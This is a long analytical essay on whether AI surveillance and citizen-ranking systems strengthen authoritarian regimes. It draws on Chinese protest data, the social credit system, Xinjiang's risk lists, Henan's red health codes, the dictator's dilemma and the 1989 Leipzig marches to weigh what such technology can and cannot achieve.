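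What people protest about matters more to the regime than how many protests there are. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44% of recorded events and homeowners 27%. Freedom House (2026) has documented 3,312 homeowner protests since 2023 and finds that complaints have shifted from developers who failed to finish flats to the companies that manage buildings and charge unreasonable fees. Most of these protesters want money or a repair. Many appeal to the government, so officials can often end the protest by paying them or pressuring an employer. A state with very good surveillance might reasonably leave these people alone and use its police against anyone who tried to link one protest to another. If China does this, thousands of recorded protests a year are compatible with highly effective political control.

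*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), suggests that surveillance may also add to discontent. People who notice that the state is watching and censoring them may trust it less, and people who trust institutions less are more likely to protest. This effect could take years to appear, whereas *AI-tocracy* measures changes from one quarter to the next. The argument is plausible, but PRIO supports it with a correlation between trust and protest, and nobody has yet shown that cameras lower trust in China enough to cancel their effect on protest.

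### The White Paper protests

The largest political protests in China since 1989 broke out less than two weeks after Freedom House published its first count. On 24 November 2022, during a long Covid lockdown, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims and delayed the fire engines. That weekend, crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities, and students gathered at dozens of universities. Freedom House notes that the Beijing crowd had come to a vigil for the dead. Many protesters held up blank white paper, and in Shanghai some called for Xi Jinping to step down.

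These cities had some of the densest surveillance in the world, and Xinjiang, where residents also protested, was the most closely policed region in China. The police failed to stop the protests because preventive policing depends on finding organisers, and these protests had hardly any. Everyone had lived under the same rules and seen the same fire, so people in different cities could decide to protest on the same evening without anyone organising it. Censors also could not find a blank sheet of paper by searching for words, and had to learn to look for pictures of it.

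Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests. Officers filled the protest sites within a day or two and stopped passers-by to search their phones for foreign apps. They telephoned or visited people who had been nearby, some of whom had told nobody they were going. Protesters suspected that police had traced them through the masts their phones had connected to. In the weeks that followed, police detained an unknown number of people, often quietly. One was Cao Zhixin, a young editor at a Beijing publishing house, who had recorded a video asking viewers not to let her and her friends disappear. Police released her on bail the following April.

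The protests didn't resume, but the arrests may not be the reason. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions, which removed the main grievance. The disease was already spreading too fast for the restrictions to hold, so the protests may only have hastened the change. A government that can identify everyone at a protest can more easily make concessions, because it can still punish the protesters. Punishing them would discourage the next protest, but it isn't clear from this case by how much.

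Smaller protests of the same kind still happen. Freedom House has documented at least 28 cases since 2024 in which a personal tragedy brought hundreds of people onto the streets, usually because they thought local officials had responded badly. In June 2026 a case of animal abuse had the same effect in Chongqing. Surveillance is probably least able to prevent this kind of protest, because most of the people involved had no plans to protest until they heard the news, which makes it difficult to predict from their past behaviour.

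### Surveillance outside China

Chinese firms have sold similar systems to much of the world. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related technology between 2008 and 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

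Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy from China, but strong democracies buy more overall. Strong democracies in the data signed an average of 18.2 import deals with all countries, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Strong democracies are generally richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. The study accounts for this by comparing surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and drones. It finds that autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI relative to their purchases of those products.

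Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases didn't start rising before the unrest. There was no such pattern in strong democracies or in purchases of other advanced technology. This looks much like how Chinese police departments responded to protests in China.

In the same years, the importing countries' political institutions got worse by several measures, but the imports may not have been the cause. A frightened government may buy cameras, arrest journalists and postpone elections all at once, and the arrests and postponements would damage its institutions even without the cameras. The study also didn't measure how much protest there was afterwards, so it is evidence of what governments want from the technology, not of whether it works.

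The evidence from individual countries is mixed. In Russia, police have used facial recognition against people who posed no danger. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. After a case like his, anyone planning a larger protest can expect the police to pursue them too. But Russia also tightened its protest laws and jailed opposition leaders over the same period, so street protest would probably have declined even without the cameras.

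India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament in March 2020 that software had identified more than 1,100 people involved in that year's Delhi riots by comparing video with photographs from driving licences and voter records. Activists have objected that the same system can identify peaceful demonstrators. Voters can still remove India's national government, so surveillance would affect its hold on power partly by affecting whether opponents can campaign.

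Several African governments bought "safe city" camera networks from the Chinese company Huawei. Beraja and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Ugandan police said cameras had helped them find some of the people they arrested after deadly protests in November 2020. Yoweri Museveni had by then ruled Uganda for more than thirty years, most of them without facial recognition, so the technology is hardly needed to explain his survival in power. In Zambia, President Edgar Lungu lost the 2021 election and left office. Nairobi had had Huawei cameras for years by June 2024, when crowds angry about a tax bill broke into Kenya's parliament and President William Ruto withdrew the bill. Iran uses facial recognition to enforce its dress code but still faced an uprising in 2026.

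None of these cases has a proper comparison, so we can't tell from them how much surveillance reduced protest. They do show that buying a camera network is not enough to prevent protest. China combines its surveillance systems with a large, disciplined police force, local party branches and control of the internet. A government that buys only the cameras may get much less from them.

### Fewer protests and longer-lived regimes

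A regime can have fewer protests without lasting longer, since most protests never threaten it. Uprisings and insurgencies accounted for a quarter of regime endings since the war. If surveillance reduced the risk from them by a quarter, the amount by which police AI weakened the effect of protest-friendly weather, the total yearly risk of a regime ending would fall by a sixteenth, from 2% to about 1.9%. The median lifetime would rise from 35 years to 37. If surveillance halved the risk from uprisings and insurgencies, the median would be about 40 years.

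These figures could be too high, because a prevented wage protest would not have brought down the government anyway. They could also be too low if surveillance prevents the rare protests that would have spread and persuaded officers to change sides. *AI-tocracy* can't show which is true, because the Chinese regime survived throughout the period it covers.

Studies that compare many countries come closer to the question, though none measures how surveillance affects how long regimes last. In *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) conclude that progress in AI and communications technology has held back democracy in many countries over the past ten years. They argue that rulers hold large administrative databases, which the new tools make more valuable, while civil society groups have nothing comparable. However, the study treats AI and communications technology together,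 and it measures the development of democracy, which is different from regime survival because a dictatorship can fall to a coup without ever becoming more democratic.

In *Disinformation and Regime Survival*, Sato and Wiebrecht (2024) examined 148 countries between 2000 and 2022 and found that autocracies that spread more disinformation were less likely to begin democratising. Disinformation is a different tool of control from surveillance, and the outcome they studied again leaves out cases where one dictatorship replaces another.

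Democracy Digest cites a widely repeated finding by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. The year 2000 marks the spread of digital tools, but police facial recognition only became common in the following decade, so AI can't explain the early part of the increase.

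The mix of dictatorships also changed. Military regimes, about 13% of which fell each year, shrank from 38% of autocracies to less than 10%. If 4% of all the others fell each year throughout, this shift would have lowered the average annual risk from 7.4% to 4.9% and raised the median lifetime from about 9 years to about 14, without any individual regime becoming more secure. That increase, which has nothing to do with technology, is a third of the one Kendall-Taylor and her colleagues describe.

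It will be difficult for a long time to test directly whether surveillance keeps regimes in power, because regimes fall so rarely. If half of the world's 92 autocracies installed surveillance that cut their yearly risk of falling by a quarter, from 4.9% to 3.7%, about 17 regimes would fall in that half over ten years and 22 or 23 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Researchers would need about fifty years of records to be reasonably confident that the surveillance had made a difference, and the technology would have changed greatly by then.

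## What citizen-ranking systems do

Identifying an opponent deters people only if some consequence follows, and citizen-ranking systems supply one. China's social credit system, the best-known example, does not give every citizen a single score, though people often imagine that software assigns one and adjusts it as it watches them. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who translates Chinese legislation, has been correcting this mistake since 2017. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) notes that the government's 2025 guidelines still don't provide for such a score. The mistake persists even in research, where Sania and colleagues cite social credit as a mass surveillance system that scores behaviour.

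### What the social credit system contains

China's social credit project dates from the State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, describes competing ministries and local governments that each built their own version, though outsiders took the project for one centralised system. These versions fall into court blacklists, regulatory records and local points schemes.

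The court blacklist has the harshest penalties for individuals. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published the names and partly hidden identity numbers of people who defy court judgments, typically by not paying a debt. Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, reports that the court also works through transport authorities and financial institutions to stop people on the list from buying luxury goods and tickets for planes and high-speed trains. By July 2019 courts had listed 14.5 million people and blocked about 27.3 million plane ticket purchases and nearly 6 million train ticket purchases, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019).

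The list has since begun to shrink. Courts added 2.457 million entries in 2024 and removed 2.821 million (Zhitong Finance (2025)), and the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to parliament, gives a further fall of 5.2% in 2025. The Financial Times put the number of people listed in December 2023 at 8.54 million. If each entry is one person, about 7.8 million remained at the end of 2025, or 0.7% of Chinese adults. Court officials attribute the fall to better compliance, but part of it may be because courts leave debtors with no assets off the list and give some others a grace period.

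Most social credit records concern businesses. The national platform holds 80.7 billion records on 180 million businesses, or about 450 each (Xinhua, *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development*, 2025). The government is also closer to an overall rating for companies than for people. In March 2026 it published an *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*.

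Beijing controls the system's rules more tightly than its daily operation. A national catalogue, renewed in April 2026, limits public credit information to 13 categories and basic penalties to 14 (gmt8press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026)). The Party and State Council's general policy guidelines of March 2025, the *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), make the national platform the "general hub" for sharing records but leave each ministry to set the conditions for its own blacklists. Local governments may rate individuals as a guide to giving rewards, but may not use private information or anything unrelated to credit. Any penalty that reduces a person's rights must have a basis in a law or regulation.

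That restrains local officials more than it restrains the state, which writes the laws. The same guidelines add blacklists for the property market, the internet and the labour market, and restrict blacklisted people's access to civil service jobs. China had still not passed a national social credit law by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

### Points in Rongcheng

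Local points schemes come closest to the popular image of citizen ranking. By 2018, 43 city governments were running social credit pilots, but most were platforms for sharing data between offices and made little use of advanced algorithms, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy.

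Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, has the most famous scheme. The scheme began in 2013 and gave every adult resident 1,000 points. The journalists Simina Mistreanu, in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (2018), and Zeyi Yang, in MIT Technology Review (2022), reported some of its early rules.

| Event | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Traffic ticket | −5 |
| "Spreading harmful information" online | −50 |
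| Award from a city department | +5 |
| Award from the city | +30 |
| Winning a national sports or cultural competition | +40 |

Residents could also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity. The total determined a grade from A+++ to D, but some offences lowered the grade directly. Drunk driving, for example, dropped a resident straight to C. People with top grades could borrow public bicycles without a deposit, saved about $50 on heating each winter and got better terms on bank loans. Liu's *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit* describes how the city's Communist Party committee scored its own members on an additional scale that required regular volunteering.

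These rewards were too small to change how most people lived, but the scheme also had a political side. Residents lost as many points for posting "harmful information" as for ten traffic tickets. Yang describes a resident who lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly circulating letters online about a medical dispute. The resident evidently kept circulating them as the points ran out, so the deductions were not much of a deterrent.

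In December 2020 the State Council told local governments to define credit information more narrowly, to prevent abuse (China Justice Observer). Rongcheng then dropped some of its more controversial criteria and let residents opt out. It is unclear how many still actively participate, but few people in pilot cities seem to have noticed the schemes. In a 2018 survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 43% of respondents lived in a place with a government pilot, and only 11% of those knew they were in one.

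### What Chinese people think of it

In the same survey, Kostka questioned 2,209 internet users aged 14 to 65. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, a commentary on the results, reports that 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Some may have hidden their doubts, as people do in a dictatorship, though half of the sample chose the strongest form of approval. A bigger problem is that more than 80% used a commercial scheme, usually Sesame Credit, which gives customers of the Alibaba group perks such as renting things without a deposit. Approval was highest among richer, better-educated city dwellers, who could use the most perks. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people would accept a political score.

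Xu, Kostka and Cao tested that more directly in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022). In 2019 they randomly divided 750 students at three Chinese universities into four groups. One group read about the system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, another about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, a third about both, and the control group about neither. Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repressive use lowered it by 12%, to about 6.6, while reading about the drunk driver did not raise it. The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media, perhaps because the repressive use surprised them more.

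State media rarely mention that social credit is used for political repression. Xu and his colleagues read 646 reports on social credit from the three main outlets and found that 2.8% were at all negative. Only one sentence in one article mentioned political repression, yet at least ten local governments had written penalties for petitioners or protesters into their schemes. Support thus depends partly on people not knowing about the repression, but the score of 6.6 is still well above the midpoint. Students who read a paragraph about a stranger may also react less strongly than people who see a neighbour punished.

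In Liu's survey of urban adults in early 2020, average support was 3.60 on a five-point scale for both the monitoring and the penalties. Respondents were keen for the systems to record domestic violence and misbehaviour on trains, and over 40% wanted to include people who "spread rumors online". They had mixed feelings about recording protests and petitions. The least popular penalty, which courts already impose, was keeping a blacklisted person's children out of private schools. Party members were less supportive than other citizens, possibly because schemes like Rongcheng's place extra demands on them.

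### Risk lists in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang have used a much harsher ranking system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data and sends officers lists of people to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' phone app and found that it marked 36 types of person for attention. Grounds for suspicion included using an unusual amount of electricity and seldom leaving by the front door.

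A flag led to a visit, an interrogation and a decision by local officials, often within days. In one week in June 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to police bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. Officials can't have had evidence of a planned crime against more than a small fraction of these people. PRIO describes the IJOP's risk scoring as AI-driven, but the system needed neighbourhood committees, local cadres and a dense network of police stations to act on its lists.

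Officials in Xinjiang also sorted residents by hand. The Economist reported in 2018 that they classed people as trustworthy, average or untrustworthy using criteria such as being Uyghur, being between 15 and 55, praying five times a day, owning a passport and having relatives abroad. Residents could not change their ethnicity or age, and a Uyghur who obeyed every rule could still end up in a camp, because the categories were for choosing whom to remove. Rongcheng's points were supposed to change behaviour, so residents there had to be able to earn them back.

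### Health codes and the Henan depositors

The pandemic health codes covered nearly everyone in China and took effect immediately. A phone app assigned each person a colour based on travel history, test results and contacts, and guards checked it at the entrances to stations, shops and offices. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that people with a red code often got no explanation and had no workable way to appeal.

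In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. Depositors from across China planned to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in June to demand their money. When they scanned the city's code on arrival, their health codes turned red, although many came from places with no outbreak. Some who had stayed at home and scanned a picture of the code also turned red. The city's disciplinary authorities later punished five officials and admitted that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were not in Zhengzhou.

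The red codes delayed the protest by only a few weeks. On 10 July about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat many of them. The next day officials announced they would start repaying the smaller accounts. The codes had stopped individual travellers with little effort and without arrests, but the depositors still wanted their money, and the scandal made the codes hard to use the same way again.

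### What a universal score would add

If a government did build the system many people imagine, with one score for every adult that affected every important service, it would differ from ordinary surveillance mainly in how it punished people.

Automatic penalties take almost no labor to impose. Chinese courts blocked about 33 million ticket purchases in six years. If an officer had spent half a day enforcing each one in person, the work would have occupied about 11,000 officers for the whole period. Automation also lets the state impose penalties more often, and a penalty that nearly always follows an offense can deter people even if it is small enough to create few martyrs. A universal score would let the state punish political acts in unrelated areas of life. Someone who signed a petition might find a month later that a loan had become more expensive, and might never be sure why. Secrecy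 would weaken the deterrent, however, because people can't learn to avoid an act if they don't know it is punished.

Family and friends would apply pressure that the police could not. If an opponent's penalty also fell, at half strength, on three relatives, the household would lose two and a half times as much as the opponent alone, and the relatives, who see the opponent every day, would have a strong reason to intervene. Friends might keep their distance, and an organiser whom people avoid can't recruit. In a survey of 2,028 Chinese internet users that Xu and colleagues analysed, 62% said they would look differently at a friend with a low score or hesitate to think well of them. But families can also help people get round penalties. Cao describes a blacklisted debtor named Gu who made payments through his parents-in-law's bank cards, including more than a hundred transfers of over 10,000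 yuan each, and took 25 trips abroad.

The power of a citizen-ranking system would depend largely on how many necessities the state controlled. A low score that took away someone's job, flat and food ration at once could be fatal, while one that removed only a heating discount would be an annoyance. North Korea has ranked its population in this way for more than sixty years without AI. According to Robert Collins's *Marked for Life* (2012), officials sorted families into loyal, wavering and hostile classes based on their ancestors' history, and that status, called *songbun*, has affected access to universities, good jobs and homes in Pyongyang ever since. *Songbun* mattered less after the famine of the 1990s, when people began to buy in markets what the state had stopped providing. A universal score would similarly be most powerful in an economy with few private employers, landlords or shops.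 In a market economy, a state that could block digital payments could partly restore people's dependence on it, because even private sellers need to be paid.

### Where a universal score would break

A single score that combines many kinds of behaviour is a poor guide to loyalty. Under Rongcheng's early rules, a "harmful" post cost 50 points. A critic could earn those points back with two city awards, while a loyal but careless driver could lose as many through ten traffic tickets. An organiser who drove carefully and gave to charity could keep an excellent grade. Police looking for opponents would do better with a separate watchlist. Officials would also have reasons to manipulate the score, to make their district look obedient or to sell points to people who needed them.

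The score would also be least effective against the most determined opponents. Once someone has reached the bottom grade and lost every service, the score can't punish another offence, and only arrest remains as a threat. People in this position also have more reason to join together. A ruler could avoid this by always leaving them something to lose and a way to raise their grade, but that would make each penalty milder.

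Mistakes would have wider effects under a universal score than they do with separate lists. If one in 10,000 of the records on China's national platform were wrong, and errors fell at random, about 4% of businesses, or nearly 8 million, would have at least one false entry. A mistake in a tax record now causes trouble with the tax office, but with a universal score it could also stop the owner from boarding a train or enrolling a child in school. China has procedures for correcting records and restoring credit, and better software might catch many errors. More accurate data would not address the worry of some of Kostka's interviewees that the rules would not apply equally to "people in powerful positions".

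Resentment would probably grow with the number of people affected. Repression in Xinjiang mostly affected minorities whom other Chinese people rarely met, and state media controlled what was known about it. The health codes applied to everyone, so people who had never heard of the Henan banks could easily imagine getting a red code themselves. Nationwide protests against Covid controls came five months after the depositors' codes turned red. A ruler could limit the danger by using the score politically against only a few people at a time. The survey evidence suggests that most of the public might not notice, though the political use would be harder to hide if it punished more people.

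## Why a ruler who watches everyone can still be misinformed

People who fear punishment hide what they think, so rulers have trouble knowing who is loyal among nearly everyone they govern. A points scheme doesn't easily solve this, because a careful critic can look like a loyal citizen. More surveillance may make people hide their views better.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to criticise him, and the less he knows about who really supports him, because his enemies praise him too.

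Suppose a fifth of a ruler's officials are disloyal. If half of those complain openly, the ruler can dismiss them, and only one in nine of the remaining officials is disloyal. If all the disloyal officials are too afraid to complain, every official professes loyalty, so the ruler cannot tell whom to dismiss and one in five is still disloyal.

In Wintrobe's account, rulers respond by buying loyalty as well as punishing disloyalty. They pay important supporters more than they could earn elsewhere, so even an official who dislikes the ruler has a lot to lose if the ruler falls. This is expensive, and the ruler still can't tell who would stay if the money ran out.

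### Hidden opposition and sudden revolution

The economist Timur Kuran extended the problem from officials to the whole public, most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Preference falsification, as he called it, means publicly professing support for something one privately opposes. It goes further than keeping quiet, because a shopkeeper who puts a party slogan in the window helps convince the neighbours that the party is popular.

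There is good evidence that people in China hide opposition to the Communist Party. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) asked some people directly whether they supported the party, and more than 90% said they did. Others took part in a list experiment, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. A random half get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If their average count is 0.6 higher than the other half's, about 60% of people agree with that statement. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%. The researchers also estimated that fear of repression kept about 40% of people from joining protests against the regime.

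In Kuran's theory, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must protest before that person will. The threshold depends on how much the person dislikes the regime, how unpleasant it is to keep pretending to support it, and how dangerous it is to stop. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had used the same idea in 1978 to explain riots. In a society of ten people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first person protests unprompted, the second joins because one person is protesting, the third joins because two are, and soon all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, nobody joins the first.

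| Thresholds of the ten people | Average threshold | How many protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 8.1 | 1 |

A ruler who measured the average threshold could hardly tell the first society from the second, although the first has a revolution and the second has only one protester. A ruler who counted protesters couldn't tell the second society from the third, even though one more protester would bring out everyone in the second and make no difference in the third.

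The Chinese government may have faced this uncertainty in October 2022, when a man hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge calling Xi Jinping a dictator. The police took him away and no crowd formed. Six weeks later, after the fire in Urumqi, some of the White Paper protesters chanted his slogans.

Surveillance raises people's thresholds for joining a protest. Suppose the police can punish k people from a crowd of n, each with a penalty F, and that protesting is worth v to a particular person. That person joins when v is greater than (k/n)F, so the crowd must be larger than kF/v. If better surveillance doubles k, every threshold doubles. The first society's thresholds become 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and only one person protests. Automatic penalties could remove safety in numbers entirely, because k equals n if the state can punish everyone in a crowd of any size. People would then join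 only if they cared enough to accept the penalty, or if they thought the regime was about to fall and could no longer impose it.

But nobody can observe v. After the cameras go up, the ruler sees fewer protests and can't tell whether people are happier or only more frightened. If they are frightened, the calm depends on the police staying as capable as people believe. If k halves again, perhaps because officers hesitate, all ten people march.

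### Leipzig in 1989

East Germany is the strongest evidence that surveillance alone is not enough to foresee a revolt, because the Stasi and its informers watched people there so closely. On 31 August 1989 the Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out. One of them assured him that it was not.

The following Monday, about a thousand people gathered after the weekly peace prayers at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, some to demand reform and others the right to leave. By 25 September the Monday crowd had reached several thousand. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched, although many had heard rumours that troops would shoot. The security forces were there in large numbers but held back. More than 100,000 people came the next Monday, and Erich Honecker, the party leader, resigned two days later. By early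 November the crowds had grown to several hundred thousand, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened.

Susanne Lohmann studied these marches in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994). In Kuran's account a big crowd mainly makes protest safer, and Lohmann added that it also gives people information. Someone with private complaints about the regime doesn't know how many others share them, and can dismiss a march by a few known dissidents. A march by thousands of ordinary people, at real risk to themselves, is much stronger evidence that the regime has failed. People therefore watched how large the crowd was, whether it was growing, and who was in it. This helps explain why the Stasi's knowledge of the opposition was of so little use. It had informers inside the dissident groups, but most of the marchers on 9 October belonged to no group.

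Few other East Germans expected the revolution of 1989 either. Kuran cites a survey by the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, which asked East Germans a few months after the Wall fell whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5% had, 18% had expected one but not so quickly, and 76% said they were completely surprised.

The Stasi's reports in 1989 described public anger about shortages, travel restrictions and the leadership's refusal to reform. Honecker reportedly complained that he could read the same things in the Western press. East Germany's leaders had a fair idea that people were unhappy, but they had no way to know how many would act on it, and they ignored much of the information they had. Software might have helped them estimate that number, but it wouldn't have made them take the reports seriously.

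### Censors trained on censored speech

Preference falsification also affects software that learns from what people write. A program that detects forbidden posts has to learn from examples of them. Where repression is heavy, people write fewer such posts, so the program has fewer examples and makes more mistakes. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

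Yang tested this with an experiment on Chinese censorship data, which Farrell (2023) describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and a model that a Chinese social media company had used to score posts for political sensitivity. Yang found that an AI censor's accuracy fell as earlier repression increased, and fell further during political crises, when people began to write what they had kept to themselves. Adding more Chinese posts barely helped, because the same opinions were missing there too. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, who faced no such censorship, improved accuracy significantly.

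In a crisis, more sensitive posts would get past censorship software even if it stayed as accurate as before. Suppose that in normal times 100 posts in a million are sensitive and the software misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. In a crisis, 10,000 in a million are sensitive, and 1,000 would get through at the same error rate. If the software now misses 30%, 3,000 get through. In this invented example, the number of missed posts rises 300-fold, with a factor of 100 due to the surge in sensitive posts and only a factor of three due to the software getting worse. Human censors would face the same surge, and they read more slowly than software.

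The Twitter result means that a repressive state can partly repair its software with data from freer countries. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) notes the irony that democratic openness could help these states censor their own citizens. Law is more doubtful about the repair, because people inside China use puns and allusions that rarely appear on foreign platforms, and foreign workers hired to write sensitive examples wouldn't know them. He advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly, so that censors can't collect the coded language from their writing.

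Newer language models have weakened Yang's argument as it applies to censorship, because their training text includes much foreign criticism of the Communist Party. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports on a leaked dataset for training such a model to find sensitive content. Xiao Qiang, who researches Chinese censorship at Berkeley, has said that a language model trained this way would allow much more efficient and fine-grained control than keyword filters and manual review.

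Censorship still affects these models. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with software trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks and which is about one-twentieth the size. The programs represented each word by the words that appeared near it, and they learned very different associations for words such as "democracy" and "freedom". But a model trained on flattering text about Mao can still recognise an insult to him. The mistakes people notice in Chinese chatbots often come from excessive caution. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, a 2026 interview, the political scientist Jennifer Pan describes asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall and having the whole conversation deleted when Mao came up.

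Better models can largely solve the problem of recognising written criticism, but estimating how much criticism people are holding back is harder. A model can learn from Twitter posts how people express anger at the government in Chinese, but not how many people in Chengdu feel it.

### Officials who falsify reports

A ruler also depends on officials for information, and they have reasons to lie even when the public is honest. The worst case on record is probably the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. Small exaggerations could add up to an error this large. If officials at each of five levels, from the village to the province, added about 13% to the figure they received, the total would be roughly 370 million. The state then took grain from the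 villages based on the inflated figure, and tens of millions of people starved.

Automated systems give officials new data to falsify. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials will suppress alerts when their superiors want to hear about stability, and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have a reason to exaggerate how reliable it is. A leader may trust the resulting numbers more than an official's letter because they come from a computer.

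Automation can also remove the officials who lie. Roberts, Yang's co-author, says in Truex's interview that a government with machines would need to rely less on people whose incentives differ from its own. Air pollution is a good test because Chinese cities switched from manual to automatic monitoring on different dates. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% as soon as monitoring became automatic, and stayed higher. Local officials had presumably been understating the pollution, since the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Some cheating continued after the switch. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors to lower the readings, and a court later convicted them.

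A sensor can record dust without an official's help, but dissent is harder to measure because someone has to decide whether a gathering was a riot, a religious meeting or a queue. Software then learns from those decisions. Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in a 2022 essay for *Foreign Affairs* that such software could feed a ruler's errors back to him. All countries have trouble with biased software, but autocracies have fewer critics who are free to point out the bias.

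Surveillance software can preserve or enlarge a small error in police records. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of dissent, but the records show 60% of it in the first because officers used to patrol there more. If software sends patrols in proportion to the records, officers will keep finding 60% of the dissent in the first district, and the error will never correct itself. If the software concentrates patrols further, for example in proportion to the square of each district's recorded dissent, the first district's share of the records rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% in successive rounds. The police would then have almost no information about the second district, where half of the dissent is, and their records would appear to justify the patrols. A ruler's theories can distort the records in the same way. If he believes that foreigners are behind the protests, officers will write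 down foreign contacts whenever they find them, and the software will learn to treat such contacts as a sign of protest.

A competent security service could take a simple precaution against this, as statisticians would, by sending some patrols at random and comparing what they found. Telling the ruler that his theory was wrong would be harder. Farrell says that the essay's bold statements were closer to claims of plausibility than to proven results, and nobody has documented a spiral of this sort inside an AI-based police system.

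### What people do and what they complain about

Those who expect surveillance to solve the dictator's dilemma can reasonably argue that behaviour is often harder to fake than opinions, because people have to travel, buy things and talk to their friends. PRIO notes that China's transport and payment systems generate data that feed into surveillance. If thousands of workers in one town stop buying meat and start withdrawing their savings, the government can see trouble coming without asking anyone's opinion, even if those workers praise the party at meetings.

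Censorship also deprives a ruler of less information than it might seem to. Platforms can keep copies of the posts they delete, so the state can still read what other citizens can't. The state loses only the posts that people never write, but there are many of these. In a survey reported in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% of 523 Chinese social media users said they censored themselves to some degree, and one of their reasons was to avoid a police summons.

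Private messages are the most revealing source, but only for as long as people think they are private. A ruler has to let people know he is watching to deter dissent, but has to hide it to learn what they think, so the same system can't fully do both. Once WeChat users saw their jokes vanish, they had a reason to be as careful in a message as in a public post. Records of purchases and journeys stay more reliable when people know they are watched, because people can't easily stop shopping or travelling. But these records are less informative, since someone's shopping doesn't show what that person would do if a thousand neighbours were already protesting in the street.

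Dictatorships have also found less intrusive ways to learn about discontent. Some run secret opinion polls that only officials may read, and some invite petitions. Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), which draws on archives from communist Europe and China, describes how these governments studied citizens' complaints as well as police reports. People complain to officials only if they expect an answer, so a steady flow of letters suggests some trust. In Bulgaria, complaints fell in the years before communism collapsed, and this should have worried the party more than a rise.

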